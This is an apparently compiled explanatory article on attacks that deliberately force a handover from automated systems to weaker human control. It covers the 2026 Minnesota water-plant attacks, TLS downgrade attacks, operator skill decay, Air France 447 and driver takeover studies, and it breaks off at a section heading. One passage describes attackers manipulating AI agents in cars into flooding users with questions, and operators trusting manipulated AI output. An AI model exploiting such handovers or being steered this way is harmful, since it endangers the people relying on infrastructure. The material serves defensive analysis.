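# Attacks that exploit the handover from automated systems to degraded human control

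## What is an attack on the handover from automation to people?

Automated systems run much of the world's water supply, electricity, transport and medicine, and when they stop, the work usually falls back to people. The handover is the transfer of control from the machine to a person. The fallback is whatever takes over, which can be a person, a simpler machine or sometimes just a safe stop. People who take over tend to have less practice, less information or less time than the normal system had, so a period of degraded control follows. An adversary can deliberately cause this by making the automation fail, and the harm then depends largely on how well people manage without it.

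Such an attack hit Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, on 27 July 2026. That morning a water operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that crews took the plant offline, asked residents to save water and drew on a reserve in a local tank. Workers then took manual control of the pump, and the water was flowing again within a couple of hours. The cause was a cyberattack on the plant's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The same wave of attacks hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota.

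The event had three stages. In the first, the induced failure, someone deliberately stopped the automation. In the second, the handover, an operator noticed the problem, crews looked for the cause, and people began to run the pump themselves. The third, degraded control, lasted much longer than the outage. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) describes the city about a week later, when the two people in the public works department were still running the plant by hand and nobody could change the treatment without being inside the building. This was partly because the city had chosen to disconnect the plant from the internet to keep the attackers out.

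The stages can be hard to tell apart. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports the city's statement that the attackers shut down the controls, and with them the well and the plant. According to McLaughlin, however, crews took the plant offline while they investigated. If McLaughlin is right, some of the outage came from people stopping a plant they no longer trusted, a sensible precaution that still reduces the water supply.

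Other places in the same wave fared differently. The City of Maple Plain (2026) announced that the incident had affected some automatic functions, but that staff had switched to contingency procedures and kept water and wastewater services running without interruption. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which covers incidents in at least seven states, reports that effects elsewhere included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into pipes. It lists the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how bad the impact was. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*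 (2026) gives CISA's later count for July. That count covers targeted systems, many of which may never have lost service, so it doesn't show how often people recover.

### Who is supposed to take over, and what they lose

The standard levels of driving automation are unusually explicit about when a car depends on a person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines them from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away. The handover is part of the design at this level, because the driver must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control. From Level 4 up, the car must be able to reach a stable state, such as a stop, without anyone's help.

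The usual vocabulary for attacks on industrial plants describes what the operator loses. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. MITRE ATT&CK's *Denial of Control* (2020) covers a temporary state in which operators cannot adjust a process, although the process may carry on. In Dallas in 2017, for example, staff at the emergency management headquarters could not switch off false siren alarms. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Control* (2020) covers a sustained or runaway state in which operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has stopped. MITRE files the 2026 water attacks under loss of control. Neither category specifies what the attacker hoped would happen next.

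### What the attacker wants

Some attackers who cause a handover only want the outage, or the money they can extort with it. According to MITRE ATT&CK, when ransomware got into production systems at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, it forced the company into manual operations. The handover was presumably a side effect of an attempt to collect a ransom.

Other attackers try to hinder the people they expect to step in. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the intruders cut the power and also disabled devices that staff needed to restore it remotely, according to MITRE ATT&CK, and workers had to restore much of it by hand.

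Other attacks do their damage through how people respond to them. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues put 30 professional airline pilots in a simulator and gave them false information from safety systems. The imagined attacker never touches the flight controls. A crew that abandons a landing because of a false warning is following its training, but it also causes the disruption the attacker wanted. Smith and colleagues point out that a crew's response can amplify such an attack or cancel it entirely.

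AI systems that consult people offer a similar opening. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) considers cars in which AI agents ask the user for guidance. An attacker could trigger so many questions that the user gives rushed or inconsistent answers, which the software then treats as reliable. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, lists "brittle handoffs" and "delayed overrides" among the immediate risks. It also describes the risk that operators may trust manipulated output and fail to step in. Both papers analyze what could happen, whereas the evidence on pilots comes from real pilots facing simulated attacks.

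The public record doesn't settle which of these Braham was. By mid-August the US government had not officially named a culprit, although several experts suspected Iran. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that Iran might want to show it could cut off water to military sites and data centres, and to undermine trust in the government. A second expert, who spoke anonymously, called the activity "opportunistic". Operators were shut out of their controls, which fits an attacker who wanted an outage about as well as one who wanted a slow recovery. Because intent often has to be guessed in this way, it is safer to sort cases by their effects and mark the motive as unknown.

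### A relative from computer security

The downgrade attack is older and works in much the same way. Before two computers exchange private data over the internet, they agree on a version of an encryption protocol and on the algorithms to use. Many computers accept old, weak options so that they can still connect to old machines. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) classifies fifteen published attacks on TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Typically, an adversary interferes with the negotiation so that both computers use a weaker mode than the one they support and would otherwise use.

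The closest match to a handover is something web browsers used to do when a connection failed. Moeller and Langley (2015) explain in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* that many programs retried with an older version of the protocol, in case the other computer was an old one. This was reasonable as a last resort, but it also gave attackers a reason to make connections fail. Their remedy is for the program to flag its second attempt as a fallback, so that a server that supports a newer version can refuse it. They note that even a refusal does not prove an attack, because an ordinary network glitch leads to the same retry. A plant operator looking at a dead screen has the same difficulty telling an attack from a fault.

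In both settings, designers keep a weaker mode for emergencies, and the system switches to it when the strong mode fails. An adversary can therefore reach the weaker mode by making the strong one stop, without having to defeat it at the task it performs.

The comparison is limited because engineers can delete a weak protocol, but a water utility can't remove its operators. The IETF, which sets internet standards, formally retired two old versions of TLS in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, partly because removing them reduces what attackers can target. For manual operation, the FBI and EPA instead advise practising it and keeping the ability to do it.

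"Weaker" can also mean either less secure or less convenient here. An old protocol is less secure, which is why an attacker wants to force its use. Manual operation in Braham was laborious, but nobody could interfere with it over the internet, so the city gave up convenience and gained security. Unlike an obsolete algorithm, an operator also improves with drills and loses skill without them.

The handover can also go from a person to the automation. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) surveys threats to four-legged robots that people steer from a distance. It discusses letting the robot take over when its operator becomes impaired, for instance by motion sickness from a headset, but adds that an adversary must not be able to trigger that transfer in order to remove the person and face the less capable software. In either direction, the attacker forces a change to a weaker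 controller, which is usually a person.

### The arithmetic of induced failure

People deal with breakdowns all the time, so it may not be obvious why an adversary should change the risk very much. The numbers below are invented, but they show why. For any automated system with a human fallback,

P(loss) = P(failure) × P(no recovery given failure)

where a loss is the outcome that everyone wants to avoid, such as a town without water. Say the automation fails at random once in 100,000 hours, and people fail to recover one time in five. Then

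1/100,000 × 1/5 = 1/500,000

or one loss in 500,000 hours, which is about 57 years of continuous running. That looks like a safe system. But the people in it are not good at recovery; a one-in-five chance of failing is poor. The long record without a loss comes mostly from how seldom anyone has to try.

An adversary can also cause the failure deliberately. The figure of one in 100,000 describes how often parts wear out and software crashes, so it can't be used to estimate how often someone will attack. Each failure the adversary causes still has a one-in-five chance of causing a loss. If the adversary causes one failure a year, attacks alone produce a loss every five years on average, roughly eleven times as often as accidental failures do.

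This also changes which improvements are worth making. If the automation becomes ten times more reliable, accidental losses fall to one in 5 million hours, but an induced failure still ends in a loss one time in five. Halving the chance that people fail to recover halves the risk from both accidents and attacks. More reliable automation may even increase the risk from attacks, if people who see fewer breakdowns get less practice and fail to recover more often.

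The formula still holds under attack, but P(failure) becomes the probability that someone tries to cause a failure and succeeds. Good security lowers this probability, for example by following CISA's advice to take control equipment off the open internet. Nobody can estimate it from maintenance records, because it depends on what an attacker wants. The recovery figure of one in five can change too. If it came from experience with accidents, it will be too optimistic when an adversary hampers recovery. Stored water in the tower and an operator who notices the problem early, both of which Braham had, allow more time for recovery.

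### Why ordinary safety analysis misses it

Safety engineers often work with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. They estimate how often each component fails and multiply the probabilities when two must fail together. Two pumps that are each down for one hour in 1,000 will both be down for one hour in a million, if the failures are independent. If the pumps share a weakness, an adversary who can stop one can probably stop the other, so the one-in-a-million estimate no longer holds.

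Smith and colleagues make this criticism of aviation, where safety-oriented design deals with random mechanical, electronic or human failure but not with deliberate attempts to subvert the system. However, in surveys they cite, the prevailing view among pilots and other aviation professionals was that existing safety systems and culture already take care of such attacks. That view has some merit, because a crew trained for an instrument failure has a procedure to follow whatever the cause. But it is a claim about how well crews recover, and accident statistics mostly measure how rarely they need to.

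In an attack, failures are not independent across sites or within them. With the invented numbers above, the chance that ten separate plants all break down at random in the same hour is one in 10^50, so planners would ignore it. An adversary who finds the same weakness in all ten can disable them in a day. If each town then has a one-in-five chance of failing to recover, the probability that at least one fails is about 89 percent. That figure assumes that the ten plants don't all rely on the same few engineers for help.

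Some methods analyse accidents and attacks together. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) uses diagrams that distinguish an attacker's steps from accidental component failures. The mathematics is harder than in either field alone because attackers can react to failures they observe, which makes even the total cost of an attack strategy random. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of such methods, adds that safety and security can conflict, as when a locked door keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Disconnecting Braham's plant was a mild case of this conflict, since it kept intruders out but required two employees to stay at the building. Any such model also needs an estimate of how often people recover, which has to come from experiments, drills and real incidents.

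*Automation, Autonomy & Megacities 2025* (Bochman and Assante, 2017), from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was an early warning about the same problem at the scale of whole cities. It presents imaginary news reports of infrastructure crises in Bangkok, Shanghai, Mexico City and New York, each followed by an imaginary investigation. The stories are fiction based on the trends of the time, so they aren't evidence of how often such crises happen. Bochman and Assante called the crises "actually quite likely", but 2025 passed without any of the four. In the Shanghai story, a faulty software update starts the crisis, with no attacker involved. The idea that has aged best is "restoration overload", in which cities install so many connected devices that staff cannot get round to them all after a shared failure or an attack. Bochman and Assante recommended a "strategic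 pause" to weigh the benefits of automation against this kind of risk, though they assumed most people wouldn't understand the rationale.

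## Why do people get worse at work that machines usually do?

How well people recover when automation fails depends partly on the automation itself, because it shaped what they did while it was working. Researchers still start from the explanation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about people who run industrial plants.

### Bainbridge's argument

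A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, and the operator has to do the rest. The machine does the routine work, while the person monitors it and takes over when something abnormal happens.

Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. When experienced operators change the output of a plant, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Novices overshoot, correct and overshoot again. A former expert who has spent years watching a plant run itself may be a novice again when taking over. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the operator needs to be more skilled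 than average.

Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which operators use to work out what to do about an unfamiliar fault. People recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have time to do that.

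People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also has to judge whether the computer is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

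Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. One engine was gradually failing, but the autopilot kept correcting for it, so the pilot didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

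Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Some operators seem to have felt this lack of practice themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge based this argument on small studies of the time and didn't test it as a whole, but it has lasted well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend on technology and concludes that the machines have become faster and more reliable while the ironies remain.

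### Three mechanisms

A person may handle a takeover badly for several reasons, which an onlooker may not be able to tell apart. They may have lost the skill through lack of practice, which usually takes months or years. They may still have the skill but have lost situation awareness, meaning they don't know what is happening, what it means or what is likely to happen next. This can happen within minutes, even to an excellent operator. Researchers call someone who has lost track of the task while monitoring automation "out of the loop". The person may also not notice that the automation has failed, because their attention has drifted or because they trust a machine that has always been right.

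The remedy depends on whether the person has lost the skill or stopped paying attention. Practice restores a lost skill, but it won't help someone who practised yesterday and hasn't really looked at the display for the past forty minutes.

People can trust a machine too much without having lost any skill. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which volunteers watched simulated flight instruments, some with a computer's help. When the computer failed to point out events that the instruments plainly showed, the volunteers using it missed about 41 percent of them, while those without a computer missed 3 percent. People did even worse when the computer gave wrong information. The volunteers didn't have years of practice behind them, so skill decay can't explain the difference between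 the groups.

Professionals can also rely on automation instead of checking for themselves. Kaber and Endsley describe the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which killed everyone on board but one. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off. They relied on an automatic warning instead of checking the flaps manually, and the warning failed.

### Losing track of the task

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules, and varied how much of the deciding people did themselves. Then the expert system failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to reach a decision without it. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to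 passively following the system's solution. According to a summary of the experiment by Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, people who had kept more of the decision for themselves were better able to do the task by hand when they had to.

Kaber and Endsley studied which part of the work people should keep. They asked 30 students to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, under ten levels of automation that ranged from fully manual to fully automatic. The levels differed in how they split four tasks between student and computer: watching the screen, coming up with options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice. In some runs the automation failed three times without warning, for a minute each time. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what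 was going on. Students eliminated more boxes when they did all the planning and the computer helped to carry it out than at any other level, including those where they shared the planning with the computer.

According to Willems and Heiney, a fuller report of this research found that people recovered better after a failure if they had still been carrying out part of the task themselves, and worse if they could queue targets in advance. But situation awareness was higher at some of the more automated levels. If awareness alone explained recovery, people should have recovered well at those levels too.

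Four researchers published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in 2014 and discuss it again in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and how far it goes from gathering information towards acting on it. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation will improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

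The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely that ranking matched people's results, on a scale from −1 to +1. With more automation, routine performance improved (an average of +0.51), but manual performance after a breakdown got worse (−0.34, from nine experiments), as did situation awareness (−0.29). Results varied a good deal between experiments. Several found no effect on awareness, and two found that it improved.

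The damage looked greatest when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In experiments where it did, the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of those experiments appear to have measured such performance. The result still fits Endsley and Kiris's proposed explanation, since choosing an action is the part of the work that makes a person think the situation through.

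Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator. The crews had better situation awareness with more automation and handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve failed in the simulated plant, but the automated system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The awareness measure covered which readings mattered but not their current values. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. The first objection seems the most serious for attacks, because an induced failure removes the system that people were relying on. But Wickens and colleagues accept that the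 question is still open for complex professional work.

Willems and Heiney's own experiment, with 16 certified air traffic controllers, also had mixed results. More automation generally lowered the controllers' awareness, although partial automation lowered it more than full automation did. Where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. These results are compatible with the lumberjack effect, but the experiment mainly tested normal working, and the effect mostly concerns what happens when the automation is gone.

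### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had trained thoroughly on basic instruments early in their careers. Only two ever practised with everything off, including the flight director, a display that shows a pilot which way to steer.

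The pilots still flew well by hand. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 2 percent of the time with the autopilot and 10 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their worst result came when the cockpit was partly automated. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed their assigned speed 38 percent of the time with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 6 percent with both off.

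The thinking skills that flying requires had declined much more. Casner and colleagues next took away the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged where to break off the landing, generally by two or three nautical miles or more. Six then failed to fly the published heading, and three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all the pilots still tuned the old radio navigation equipment correctly, but they had stopped keeping track of where they were and what came next.

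Something similar happened when the experimenters secretly made one altimeter give a false reading and disabled the system that normally warns of such errors. Every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

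Casner told Inside Science that people keep hand-eye skills they have learned well, much as they remember how to tie their shoes or ride a bike. Thinking skills require a person to stop and consider the situation. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still handle the controls, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

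The 1971 experiment is stronger evidence that people lost skill, because it tested the same people twice, whereas the later study had no earlier scores to compare with. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and they suggest that pilots who stop following along while the computer navigates lose the skill. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based only on a correlation among 16 pilots.

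All of this is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's expectation that people would lose fine manual control. It is also hard to reconcile with *Flying the Needles* (2016), a simulator study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots. *Flying the Needles* claims that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills, and its long-haul pilots flew a landing approach by hand less accurately than its short-haul pilots. An earlier study of 57 Airbus pilots, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), found that practice and training affected how well they flew by hand.

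The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being off altitude by 300 feet, so their method would miss a slight loss of precision. They did report some rust. Long-haul pilots also make only a few flights a month, so part of what *Flying the Needles* attributes to automation may come from landing less often. Hand skills probably become less precise while thinking skills decline in ways that matter more, but no study has tested both in the same pilots over several years of automated flying.

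### Air France 447

The handover on Air France flight 447 failed in a way that an attacker might hope for, although nobody attacked the flight. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The main source for what followed is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

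Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do when its data were unreliable. The flight computers also switched to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift (a stall). The copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, without reliable speed readings or the stall protection they were used to.

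The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew no longer understood what the aircraft was doing. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot recognised the stall. The warning then became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed dropped too low for the computers to accept and started again when the crew lowered the nose, which was the right response. The captain came back but couldn't make sense of the situation in time either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

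AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the first two causes in the BEA's chain: the temporary disagreement between the speed readings, and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The BEA added that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and never diagnosed the stall. Flying's *The Final Chapter* describes nearly all of these events as matters of crew training and expectations. But the equipment and its regulators also contributed. AVweb notes that Airbus and Air France already knew of the icing problem and had begun modifying aircraft, but had not yet modified this one, and that the European regulator had decided not to make the change compulsory.

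The copilots lost their understanding of the situation and never regained it. They noticed the disconnection at once, so vigilance wasn't the problem. They also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they can hardly have forgotten how to do it. The crash therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the common claim that automation makes pilots forget how to fly.

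Casner and colleagues tested a related failure by giving their pilots false speed readings throughout the cockpit. Fifteen of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half had some trouble sorting the problem out. But 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, and 15 worked out what was wrong. The Air France crew did worse than almost all of these pilots, but the pilots in the study knew they were being tested in a simulator.

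### Losing a skill and never learning it

Casner and colleagues limit their reassuring result about hand skills to pilots who had mastered those skills in the first place. Bainbridge had the same worry about industry. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, which were "riding on their skills", but the next generation of operators would not have those skills. An operator who has lost a skill and one who never learned it can perform alike in an emergency, but the first probably needs a refresher, while the second needs full training.

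The clearest recent evidence that people can lose skill from using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

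This was an observational study, so something else that changed at about the same time could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen and searched less carefully without it, which would be a problem of attention and trust. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew that no help was coming. A study that followed the same doctors through a longer period without AI could show whether they had lost skill or were searching less carefully.

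In programming, the best controlled evidence is about people who never learned the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, reports an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on debugging (finding out why a program doesn't work), which is also what someone has to do when an automated system fails. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

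People who handed the work over to the assistant did badly in the quiz, and those who asked it for explanations did well. But people chose how to use it, so the more curious may simply have learned more. The experiment also covered only one short session. An earlier experiment, published by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in 2023, had a more encouraging result. They taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of them with an AI code generator. A week later, working without it, the learners who had used it did no worse than the others.

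The Polish study suggests, but can't quite prove, that experts lose what they already know. Neither programming experiment shows this. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas without the software, so the study had an earlier detection rate for comparison. Doctors who train with the software from their first day will have no such rate, so a before-and-after study could not reveal what they had failed to learn.

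## How do drivers cope when a car hands back control, and when an attack is the cause?

When an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle, its driver may have only a few seconds to take over. Few drivers have practised this, and at Level 3 they may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on such takeovers. Far fewer deal with cyberattacks, and in several of those the car never prompts the driver to act, so drivers have to notice that something is wrong and decide whether to step in.

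### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time starts with the takeover request, but researchers differ on when it ends. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others until the first deliberate attempt to control the car, usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the second definition. Returning the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one, so it reveals little about whether the driver understands the situation.

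Figures for takeover time usually come from a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues. As Liang and colleagues report it, the average was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Results from real cars can differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. Those drivers were presumably testing the cars and watching the road, so the shorter time doesn't show that simulators slow people down, but it does show that 2.72 seconds isn't a reliable figure for drivers in general.

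Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the point where the car can no longer continue. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers with 3 seconds took over in 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers with 11 seconds took 3.47 seconds. The meta-analysis also found that people with a longer budget generally took over later and did it better. A short takeover time may therefore only mean that the driver was in a hurry, and drivers in a hurry tend to overreact.

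Beyond some point, a longer time budget stops making the takeover safer, and a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues think that takeovers improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, because researchers don't agree on how to score a takeover. For example, some use the smallest margin before a collision, so a driver can score well even after braking hard enough to throw everyone in the car forward.

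Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control. A 2013 study by Gold and colleagues helped make this figure popular, but it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that much time. Researchers have since recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the scenario and on what they counted as success. Liang and colleagues compared the recommended time budgets in ten studies with the takeover times in the same studies. The budgets were 6 seconds longer on average, so most of the time is for what the driver does after first touching the controls.

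One proposal is for the car to set the time budget, meaning how long the driver has to take over, for each handover. It would predict how long the driver will need on that road and add a margin. The prediction could use cameras that track where the driver is looking, though these can be less reliable in poor light or when their view is blocked. Any time budget also depends on the car detecting in advance that it will reach its limit. If an attack causes the failure, the car may issue the takeover request late or not at all.

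Other tasks usually make drivers slower to take over, especially tasks that take thought, but the effect can be small. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, talking on the phone changed the average takeover time by less than 0.4 seconds in either direction, whereas dense traffic added about a second. Unlike a phone call, reading occupies the eyes. Drivers who had been reading took longer in an experiment by Li and colleagues, 3.61 seconds for younger people and 4.33 for older ones, but their situation was also less urgent, which may explain the delay instead.

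The type of warning also makes a modest difference. Yoon and colleagues found that drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 2.11 seconds when a sound came with it. Adding vibration as well did not make them any faster. Response times to the same warning typically differed by about a second between drivers, which is more than the difference between the best and worst warnings.

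### The slow drivers

Most takeover times are fairly short, but a minority are very long. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which non-urgent takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. An average is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much an average can hide. Takeover times often look roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Say the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the car allows 7 seconds. The share of drivers who need longer than that is

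P(T > 7) = 1 − Φ(ln(7 / median) / 0.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the median driver takes 2.5 seconds, the expression in the outer brackets comes to 2.06 and about 2 percent of drivers are too slow. If the median driver takes 5 seconds, it comes to 0.67 and about 25 percent are too slow. The average in the slower group is still only 5.7 seconds. A designer who looked at that average would think that 7 seconds was enough, and a quarter of drivers would run out of time.

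Doubling the median in this example makes late drivers more than twelve times as common. A confusing display, or anything else that slows every driver a little, can therefore cause most of its harm among drivers who were already slow.

Average takeover times are also hard to interpret because a driver who never takes over has no takeover time. The average either leaves that driver out or includes a number that the experimenter had to choose. This hardly matters when the car sounds an alarm and nearly everybody responds, but in the attack experiments many people never respond.

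### Why a quick first action isn't enough

Wang and Zhou studied what happens after the driver steps in, collecting 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, each with video and vehicle data for ten seconds before and after. The cars were at Level 2, so the drivers should already have been watching the road, and they often stepped in without a request from the car. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and kept 6,206 for closer study.

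In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off, though usually by only a fraction of a second. The danger often still grew. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. About a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

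Some of this is physics and no fault of the driver. Imagine a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, a formula from Wang and Zhou's paper shows that the time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than

10² / 30 ≈ 3.3 metres per second squared

A driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² will avoid a crash, although the time to collision keeps falling at first. A driver who brakes at 1 m/s² and never presses harder will hit the vehicle ahead, because losing the extra speed would take 50 metres and the gap is only 30. Both drivers have taken over, and an experiment that timed only their first action might give them the same score.

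Wang and Zhou also asked what makes drivers step in. They fitted a simple model of how people brake after a takeover, then used it to estimate how a person would have braked just before it. The more the car's closing speed exceeded the model's estimate for a human driver, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. Including this difference improved predictions only slightly, but the result fits the idea that drivers intervene when they see the car doing something they wouldn't do, and a Level 3 driver who is reading a book won't see it.

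These are the most realistic data on takeovers, but they include no attacks and don't come from a random sample of drivers. Many of the drives came from users of openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, who probably know more about automation than most people.

### Attacks without a takeover request

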